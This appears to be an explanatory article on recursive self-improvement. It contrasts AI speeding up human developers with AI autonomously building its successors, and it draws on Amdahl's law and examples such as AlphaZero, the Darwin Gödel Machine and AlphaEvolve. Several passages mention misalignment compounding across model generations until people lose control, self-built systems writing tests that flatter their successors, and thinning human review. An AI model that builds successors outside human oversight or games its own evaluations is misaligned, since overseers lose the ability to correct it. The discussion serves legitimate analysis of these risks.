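# Recursive self-improvement: compounding gains for AI developers and AI that builds itself

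## Where the term comes from and what it now means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to produce more capable AI systems. The term covers two very different situations. In the first, called compounding returns to developers here, people at an AI company use AI to work faster, and each better model speeds up their work on the next. In the second, fully autonomous self-building, an AI system designs, trains and validates a more capable successor without any person directing or correcting it. The system needs only enough compute, meaning the processing capacity to train models, run experiments and run the AI itself. In 2026, AI companies reported that AI was speeding up their research but that no AI was yet building its successor alone, and they discussed both under the name RSI.

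Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, but the disagreement seems to be mostly about the definition. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, although Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar figure for the share of OpenAI's code that AI wrote or co-wrote, yet OpenAI announced that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). Neither company claimed to have a system that does the whole job of building AI alone. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, and OpenAI said that it had built a "research intern" for well-defined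 tasks under human direction, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

### From Good's machine to seed AI

The idea predates the term "recursive self-improvement". In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the passage at the start of a survey of about thirty publications, along with Good's remark that such a machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

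Good started from a machine that already surpasses everyone. He left out the earlier period, which AI companies are in now, when machines help human designers without replacing them. He also assumed that each improvement in a machine's ability to design would lead to enough further improvement to keep the process going. According to Cunningham's survey, the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out an assumption of this kind in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis is open to doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Nick Bostrom was more careful than Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.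 He used "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which an AI designs an improved version of itself, and wrote only that the process might continue long enough to produce an explosion.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Cunningham and colleagues are not certain that he coined it, but they credit him with popularizing it in work from 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to understand itself, modify itself and recursively improve itself. In a chapter published in 2007, he wrote that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the program had reached a significant level of general intelligence.

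Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, read Yudkowsky as saying that self-improvement is recursive only if a system gets better at improving, not just at some task. A chess program that adjusts how it scores positions plays better after each adjustment, but its method of adjusting doesn't improve, so the gains eventually run out. If it also found a better method of adjusting, it would begin the next round better equipped to improve. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used this distinction to separate "weak" from "strong" RSI. Weak RSI tunes performance within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the method of improvement. Zhang and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly achieved strong RSI.

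Whether anyone has met Yudkowsky's condition depends on what counts as the "self". Zhang and colleagues are right if it is a model alone, but a whole company, including its staff and models, may well meet the condition, because a better model makes the company better at making models. This is one way to explain how a term for a self-rewriting program came to describe a productivity gain at a software firm. The "self" that improves has also become a series of models, since an AI company usually trains a new model and retires the old one, whereas seed AI was to rewrite itself.

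### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a large neural network that is among the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to capture the information in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

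AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models, is mostly a cycle of experiments around training. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in this cycle and sorts them into six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Suppose some researchers suspect that a model would get better at fixing software bugs if its training text included more worked mathematics. They first decide whether the idea deserves any compute, since a dozen other ideas compete for it. They then design an experiment, perhaps with two small models that differ only in how much mathematics they see, and choose a test to compare them. Next they write code to collect and filter the text, train both models and score the answers. They run the experiment on hardware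 that sometimes fails, then analyse the scores to judge whether the gain is real and would survive in a model a thousand times larger. Finally, they communicate the result to the colleagues who choose the recipe for the next big model, and someone has to decide what to do next.

In the running phase, Epoch AI lists people watching training runs and rescuing the ones that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and keeping finished models available to the public. AI already does some of this. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little guidance. Claude worked as an agent, a model that uses tools to take many steps by itself, and tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes. It confirmed a fix in about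 two hours. Favaro and Clark would normally expect the work to take two to three days.

They divide the work into engineering and research, a coarser split than Epoch AI's. Engineering corresponds roughly to building and running, and research to deciding, designing and analysing. By their account, Claude could find its own method for an underspecified engineering problem and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remained well behind them at choosing goals. The missing ability is research judgement, often called "taste", which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. Of the six phases, it matters most for the decisions at the start and the analysis near the end.

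Developers can get compounding gains when AI takes over only a phase or two of the development cycle, as long as people get through the whole cycle faster. AI can build itself fully autonomously only if no phase waits for a person. This is not quite the same as AI doing every task that people do today. Epoch AI's researchers note that AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, and that future systems could make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all.

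### What people mean by it now

Cunningham's survey shows that writers coin a great many terms for this subject and that most are dropped at once. "Recursive self-improvement" is among the few that others adopted, though with different meanings. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted these meanings in a July 2026 note. They found that everyone uses the term for feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, but people disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

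Some people count any contribution by AI to its own improvement as RSI. METR's researchers place Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in this group, along with Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. Musk's remarks about his company xAI are consistent with this. ABC News quotes him as saying in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", which describes a trend and sets no threshold. By this definition RSI is not new, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News. The definition is also too loose to exclude much. Cunningham and colleagues observe that nearly any technology in human history could be said to contribute to its own improvement.

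A stricter usage, which METR's researchers attribute to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, applies the term only to feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, and super-exponentially when the percentage itself keeps rising. This definition doesn't specify whether humans or AI do the work, so a company full of human researchers could meet it and a fully automated laboratory could fall short.

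The third usage makes full autonomy the test. METR's researchers correctly cite Favaro and Clark's essay as an example, though Clark has also used the term more broadly. The essay applies it to an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A system could meet this definition while people were still in charge of it, because it only has to be capable of working without them. The essay also refers repeatedly to "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests that there is a partial kind, and Clark (2026) said as much that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 460*, which gives two definitions. The "maximalist" version is an AI system smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and he put the chance of that by the end of 2028 at 60%. The "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, and he thought the evidence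 suggested, without proving, that it had started at Anthropic.

Usage has not settled since. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The last three words would add little if the term already implied that people were no longer involved. Usage in research papers is also inconsistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that words such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different ambitions. "Self-improvement" can describe both a model that redrafts its own answer and a model that conducts AI research.

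After Anthropic's June essay, the phrase spread on social media, and many observers objected that agents that carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the entire endeavour, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in the essay alongside a lot of sincere belief. The worry about marketing is fair, because figures on how much code engineers produce are evidence about engineers with good tools, and a name that comes from Good and Yudkowsky makes them seem to show more than that. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by not using "RSI" as a technical term.

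### Three futures

Favaro and Clark do separate the two situations when they turn to what might happen next. They sketch three futures.

In one scenario, curves that look exponential turn out to be S-shaped, and progress stalls. More data and compute might not produce research judgement, in which case progress would wait for a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's frontier models. Progress could also be limited by a shortage of chips or electricity, or by a grid that cannot expand fast enough. Even then they would expect large changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models. They think a stall is unlikely because every capability they can measure has followed the same curve, with no bend so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since an S-curve also looks exponential before it bends.

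In another possible future, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of the development work, while people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark believe their evidence points to this future. They also say it could be held back by Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. This had already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing large amounts of code.

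In the last scenario, AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement and start to build their successors. The pace of progress then depends on how much compute is available or how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. People shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Favaro and Clark are least sure what happens here to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Capable and well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or the occasional misalignment of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

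Favaro and Clark's future of compounding efficiency gains is the same as compounding returns to developers. Their future of full recursive self-improvement nearly matches fully autonomous self-building, except that people still have some part in validating the systems. A person who rejects a faulty successor and sends it back is correcting the process, which fully autonomous self-building rules out.

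People disagree about how compounding gains for developers might lead to AI that builds itself. Favaro and Clark treat full autonomy as where the present trend leads if it continues far enough, and they suggest that research judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. They concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can produce that judgement. If they cannot, developers' gains could keep compounding for years without any system that builds its successor on its own.

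Progress would not necessarily keep accelerating by itself in either future. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A company whose staff gain more from every new model may still be speeding up because of the extra chips it buys each year. An AI system that builds its own successors could take longer to build each one if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

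## Compounding returns to AI developers

AI developers get compounding returns when they use each improved model to speed up work on the next one. People choose the goals and judge the results, and AI does a growing share of the work in between. If a company doesn't use its improved models this way, AI still speeds up its work, but the gains don't compound.

Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop a new model, and a coding assistant cuts this to ten. If the company keeps the same assistant, every later model will also take ten months, so development speeds up only once. If the company instead uses each new model as the assistant for the next, development might take ten months, then nine, then eight. If this goes far enough, with each advance that speeds up AI R&D also making the next advance easier, decades of progress could happen in years, according to the *International AI Safety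 Report 2026* (2026). The report describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The gains don't have to be large or lasting. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" just as inclusively, counting cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. He also thinks researchers have neglected the "generation time", or how long it takes to go round the loop. A company that puts a slightly better model to work every two months may pull ahead of one that waits two years for a much better model.

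People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). AI is doing a growing share of the other work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model development by August 2026, up from 1% in March. It is harder to establish that better models are making each round of development faster, partly because most of the published numbers measure something else.

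### Output, speed and acceleration

People often confuse three quantities when discussing compounding returns. Output per person is how much each researcher or engineer produces. The speed of research progress is how quickly the company's models improve. Acceleration is how much that speed changes from one generation of models to the next. A company can have high output and fast progress without compounding if its speed rose once and then stayed constant.

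Most of the headline figures measure output, and even these are uncertain. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Its research staff estimated their own gain in output at about fourfold, which the company thought was somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI was speeding up the staff's labour by a factor of only about 1.55.

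Cunningham and colleagues point out that research output tends to rise by less than researchers' productivity on their own tasks, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. If researchers write twice as many experiments but have the same number of chips, the experiments will wait in a queue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company says that its available compute had also grown a lot, and it doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with measures like this one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes separate metrics for how much of the work AI does and for how this affects the pace of progress.

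Detecting acceleration requires measuring how quickly models improve over several generations. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is often used for this. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post, reports Anthropic's estimates for its own models. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The larger estimate relies heavily on Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6. Data from more models would be needed to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump.

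Even if AI progress has clearly accelerated, AI's contribution to research may not be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. AI was doing little of the research at that time. At Anthropic, for example, Claude's share of merged code was still in the low single digits until early 2025. The acceleration seems to have come from people finding a better way to train models.

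### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a computer could finish a job if it had more processors. Some parts of the job have to run one after another, and extra processors do nothing for those. If *p* is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

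However large *s* gets, the overall speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − *p*). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work, treating AI agents as the processors and the parts that need human thought as the parts that cannot run in parallel.

If a development cycle lasts 100 days and AI makes 60 days' worth of the work four times as fast, those 60 days shrink to 15 and the other 40 don't change. The cycle now takes 55 days, so it runs 1.8 times as fast, well short of four times. The table shows what happens if the AI then gets faster at the same work or learns to do more of it.

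| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share gets | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 times | 55 days | 1.8 |
| 60% | 8 times | 47.5 days | 2.1 |
| 60% | 16 times | about 44 days | 2.3 |
| 60% | without limit | just over 40 days | approaches 2.5 |
| 80% | 4 times | 40 days | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4 times | 32.5 days | 3.1 |

An AI that does 80% of the work four times as fast as people shortens the company's development cycle as much as an infinitely fast AI that does 60%. If AI does 60% of a 100-day cycle 16 times as fast, the 40 days of work left to people make up more than nine-tenths of the new cycle, and a better model can hardly shorten the rest. The maximum speedup is 2.5 times when AI does 60% of the work, 5 times at 80%, and 10 times at 90%. Developers can therefore keep gaining from one generation to the next only if AI takes on work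 that it couldn't do before.

Automating a larger share of the work may not be enough. The table assumes that AI stays four times as fast however much work it takes on, but AI labour needs compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a developer with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of compute for running AI. If the AI becomes more efficient at its existing tasks but learns no new ones, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace of progress, as in Amdahl's formula. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if the AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both increase fast enough.

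The steps in real projects also overlap. People can review one piece of code while an agent writes another, so the figures in the table are more useful as a guide to where the limits come from than as a forecast for any company.

### When people can't review the code fast enough

Anthropic's review bottleneck is a limit of this kind. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. Its customers had the same problem, and reviewers were skimming many changes instead of reading them carefully. Anthropic responded by having a team of AI agents look for bugs in nearly every change. It later tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

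There is evidence of the same thing outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests, or proposed code changes. The company met the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, and automated reviewers were covering more changes than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but this is only partly reassuring, because developers don't reverse a change until they notice a problem with it.

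Both companies eased the bottleneck by giving AI more of the work, as Amdahl's law would suggest. That work included some of the judging, though compounding returns are supposed to leave people to judge the results. The two are probably compatible as long as people still decide whether an experiment worked and whether a new model is good enough to use, since checking a change for bugs is closer to engineering. But the boundary isn't sharp, and a company that keeps giving AI more of the judging will eventually have people approving results they can't independently assess.

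### If people only set the direction

In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark argue that the gains would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. They estimate that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people spend most of their time on that and Claude handles the rest, each person steers far more work than before. They answer the objection that the part still in human hands matters most by arguing that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at.

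Amdahl's law supports part of this argument. Suppose people's decisions take up 5% of the original cycle and AI never speeds them up. If AI does the other 95% four times as fast, the whole cycle runs 3.5 times as fast. If AI does that work 16 times as fast, the whole cycle runs 9.1 times as fast, and at 64 times, it runs 15.4 times as fast. A company could therefore make large gains without automating any of its research judgement. METR (2026) made a similar point in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that Anthropic had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

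But the gains in this example shrink. Going from 4 to 16 multiplies the overall speed by 2.6, and going from 16 to 64 multiplies it by only 1.7. The cycle can never run at more than 20 times its starting speed. So Favaro and Clark are right that compounding can produce large gains while people keep setting the direction, but it can't go on indefinitely unless AI also helps people decide faster.

People could partly get round this limit by running more projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's, which assumes that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Something like this is happening at Anthropic. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, it probably wouldn't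 have been done. But extra projects speed up development of the next model only if their results feed into it, and someone has to choose among them. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

### Compilers and chip-design software

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can use the current version to build the next. This looks like a case of compounding returns, because people choose the goals and the improved tool goes back into the same work.

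The feedback from building a compiler with itself stops almost immediately. Suppose programmers change a compiler so that it produces faster code. They build the new version with the old compiler, then use the result to build the new version again. The second build runs faster because the improved compiler produced it. If they repeat this, the third build is identical to the second. Programmers who build GCC, a widely used compiler, routinely compare the two to check for errors. Any further gain depends on the programmers' next idea, and a faster compiler does little to help them have one. The compiler's share of the work doesn't grow either, since it still only translates code.

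Chip-design software is a closer match. Engineers use it to arrange and check billions of transistors, far more than they could place by hand, and they have given it more of the work over the decades. Chan and colleagues note that better chips in turn run better design tools. People still decide what to build and whether the design is good enough. By the definition used here, chip designers have had compounding returns for a long time.

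Compounding returns in chipmaking have been weak and slow. A new chip can't help design its successor until a factory has made it, and Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Cunningham and colleagues add that steady progress in semiconductors has taken ever more research effort, so better tools alone haven't sustained it. An AI company, by contrast, can use a better model in its own research almost at once.

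AI that writes chip designs doesn't automatically change this. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example in which engineers spend 20% of a project's time writing and editing candidate designs. AI that does this work 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and speeding up that work further could never make the project more than 1.25 times as fast. The 20% is illustrative, not measured, and the limit would rise if AI also sped up the specification, debugging or verification of a chip.

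Cunningham and colleagues fairly object to broad uses of "recursive self-improvement" because a definition that fits chip design will also fit many other things. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, but reply that AI may differ in how much it contributes to the next generation. As AI replaces people on more tasks, each improvement in the software speeds up a larger part of the work that leads to the next improvement.

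This makes the difference one of degree, so saying that an AI company has compounding returns isn't very informative without also saying how much of the work AI covers and how much each new model speeds up the next round. There is fairly good evidence that AI covers a wide range of the work. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, although high-level planning still made up very little of the total. The evidence that each model greatly speeds up the next round is much weaker. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration without more people or compute.

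## AI that builds its own successor without people

Fully autonomous self-building involves five conditions, and a system can meet some of them while failing others:

1. The system chooses what to try.
2. It designs, trains and evaluates a successor.
3. The successor is more capable at this same work of building AI.
4. The cycle repeats, with the successor building the next system.
5. No person steers the process or repairs it.

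People can still set an overall goal at the start. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, thinks a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break the work into smaller tasks itself. He says in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that today's models can't do this and that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve.

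The successor has to be better specifically at building AI. A model could score higher than its predecessor on science exams and be no better at designing experiments. In 2026, AIDE², an agent from the AI company Weco, spent eight days rewriting another agent's code unattended. It produced seven successive improvements, and the gains carried over to tasks it hadn't seen. But according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, nobody showed that the improved agent was any better at improving agents.

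Showing that the cycle repeats takes at least two rounds. If system A builds a better system B, this shows only that A can build a better successor. B has to build a better system C to show that it can too.

People can watch all of this without breaking the last condition. But if an engineer notices and fixes a bug in the test that compares B with A, the system has relied on a person.

Some companies define the goal more loosely. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says the turning point comes when agents write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying models, which begins "an autonomous self-upgrade cycle". This definition covers building and evaluation but not who decides what to build.

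### What "given enough compute" leaves out

Anthropic's June essay describes a system that could develop its own successor "given enough compute". This assumes a supply of chips and electricity, so the system doesn't have to run chip factories or power stations, any more than human AI researchers do. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, imagines a larger loop in which robots learn to operate machines and tools and then build more robots. That would go beyond the five conditions, all of which a system could meet inside a data centre that people built and maintain.

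It is usually clear whether a person is supplying compute or repairing the process. A technician who replaces a dead chip is supplying compute, while an engineer who works out why a training run keeps failing is repairing the process, which a fully autonomous system would have to do itself.

"Enough" needs an upper limit, because with unlimited compute, a program with very little ability could improve a model by making random changes and keeping whatever worked. A sensible limit is roughly what human researchers would need to make the same improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar limit when they define "R&D automatability", which requires AI to match human researchers' improvements "at an equal cost".

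Sakana AI believes that modest amounts of compute will be enough if systems learn more from each trial. It reports that its program ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimization problems with only 150 samples. Those problems were much smaller than training a frontier model, so the result is weak evidence about how much compute an AI would need to build its successor.

A system with enough compute may still depend on people for data. It seems fair to let it start with everything people have already collected, because human researchers start with that too. But if every new generation needs experts to write new examples or grade answers, people are still part of the cycle. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, though they also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

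The system also needs permissions, such as accounts on the computing cluster, the right to use the data and a budget. It's simplest to assume that it has these from the start, because being denied access doesn't make it less capable. Safety approval is harder to assume in advance, because a company may want someone to judge each new model before that model starts building the next one, and more compute can't replace that judgment.

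### Being able to build and being allowed to

A company whose AI system can build its own successor could decide not to let it. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about R&D in general: "Automatability does not imply automation." People might keep their research jobs because companies adopt the technology slowly or regulations require people in those jobs.

Companies may also have good reasons to hold back. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor calling full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Someone can hold this view whether or not full autonomy is possible yet. A company could also remove people from the process and find that the system makes no useful progress.

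This definition depends on what a system is able to do, which is hard to check from outside because people at AI companies are nearly always involved, whether or not the system needs them. A company's belief that its system could manage alone is weak evidence, since people easily forget the small corrections they made. The best evidence would be a run in which people gave no help, perhaps with small models to limit the danger.

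### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero is a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it started with the rules of each game and no examples of human play. For any position, its neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates the likely result of the game. The program uses these estimates to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the result more accurately and to give higher probabilities to the moves that the search rated highly. The improved network then plays the next games.

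AlphaZero began with random moves. After four hours of training, it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined for years. It passed the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two hours. The training was fast partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match with Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72.

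AlphaZero's training seems to meet several of the conditions. Nobody steered it, the cycle repeated many times, and each better network produced better games to learn from. It didn't need people to judge its progress, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

But AlphaZero never designed anything or chose what to try. People picked the games, the type of network and the learning algorithm, and these stayed the same throughout. Its successors also fail the requirement to be better at building AI, since they were better only at chess.

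### Models trained on their own answers

Language models can learn in a similar way. A model writes many answers to each problem, a checker keeps the correct ones, and training on those makes the model more likely to answer correctly. In some versions the model also writes the problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that this works where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and works less well where it can't. The quality of the data and feedback that a model generates limits how far it can improve. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), R-Zero, a system that sets its own problems, also labels the answers itself, and these labels deteriorate.

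This is closer to self-building than AlphaZero is, because a model that gets better at mathematics and programming may become more useful for AI research. It usually still fails the first two conditions, because although the model produces the data, people decide to train it this way, choose the method and judge whether the result is good enough to keep. If the model made those decisions and ran the training itself, there would be a much stronger case for calling it self-building.

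Chen and colleagues separate "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended RSI, where it also changes the test or the process of improvement. The five conditions don't explicitly require a system to change its own tests, but it would probably have to eventually. Once a successor gets every question right, the test can't be used to tell whether the next one is better. A person who writes a harder test is steering the process, but a system that writes its own might choose questions that make its successors look good. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey avoid this problem by studying bounded self-refinement, typically with people checking the outcomes.

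### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine looks more like Yudkowsky's seed AI, because it modifies its own code. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's earlier proposal, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

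The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold (the code and prompts around the model). The scaffold has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Some of the best agents descended from these lower-scoring versions.

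After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included a tool for viewing only part of a file and a routine for making several attempts and picking the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

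The agents rewrite themselves by programming, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The experiments give some support for this. When the original agent did all the rewriting, gains came early and then tapered off, whereas agents that rewrote themselves kept improving.

Even so, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't train a successor. It changes only the scaffold, not the model's weights. The results depend heavily on the model. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best scaffold reached 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini. People also chose the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't edit either. The paper leaves retraining the model to future work.

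Researchers have since removed some of these restrictions. In the original system, a fixed procedure written by people turned test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the procedure for making changes inside the code the agent can edit. They let agents evolve on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a robot. Then they tested whether those agents could produce better graders for Olympiad mathematics, a task the agents hadn't seen.

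Over 50 rounds, the evolved agents produced substantial gains, while the original agent's median gain was zero. Most of the benefit came from the part of the agent that makes changes, which had acquired features such as a memory and performance tracking. Some of the gain may have been easy to achieve, because the initial grading agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that a system can get better at improving its scaffold. The models' weights and the tests didn't change, and *Hyperagents* states that it has not established self-accelerating improvement.

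*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's descendants. This is closer to what the third condition requires, since an agent can be good at solving problems but bad at producing better agents.

A system called SIA first improves the scaffold until the gains level off and then trains the model's weights, according to *SIA* (2026). The most obvious objection to the Darwin Gödel Machine, that it doesn't change the weights, doesn't apply to SIA. But adjusting the weights of a model that people have already built is much easier than designing and training a better one from scratch.

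### Speeding up its own training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has improved the code that trains Gemini, the family of models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people set the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Gemini models suggest changes, the scoring function tests each new program, and a database stores the results for use in later suggestions.

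One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, or low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than the version experts had designed. The search took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, another example of Amdahl's law, since these figures imply that the kernel took up only around a twentieth of that time.

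This is a real feedback loop, because faster training helps Google make better Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve performs better with more capable models. But Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and thought each cycle took months. Google has since come to rely on the system more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months.

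AlphaEvolve does not build its own successor without people. People choose its goals, and it improves pieces of code but does not design or train the next Gemini. Google's engineers decide which improvements to use, and they build the model.

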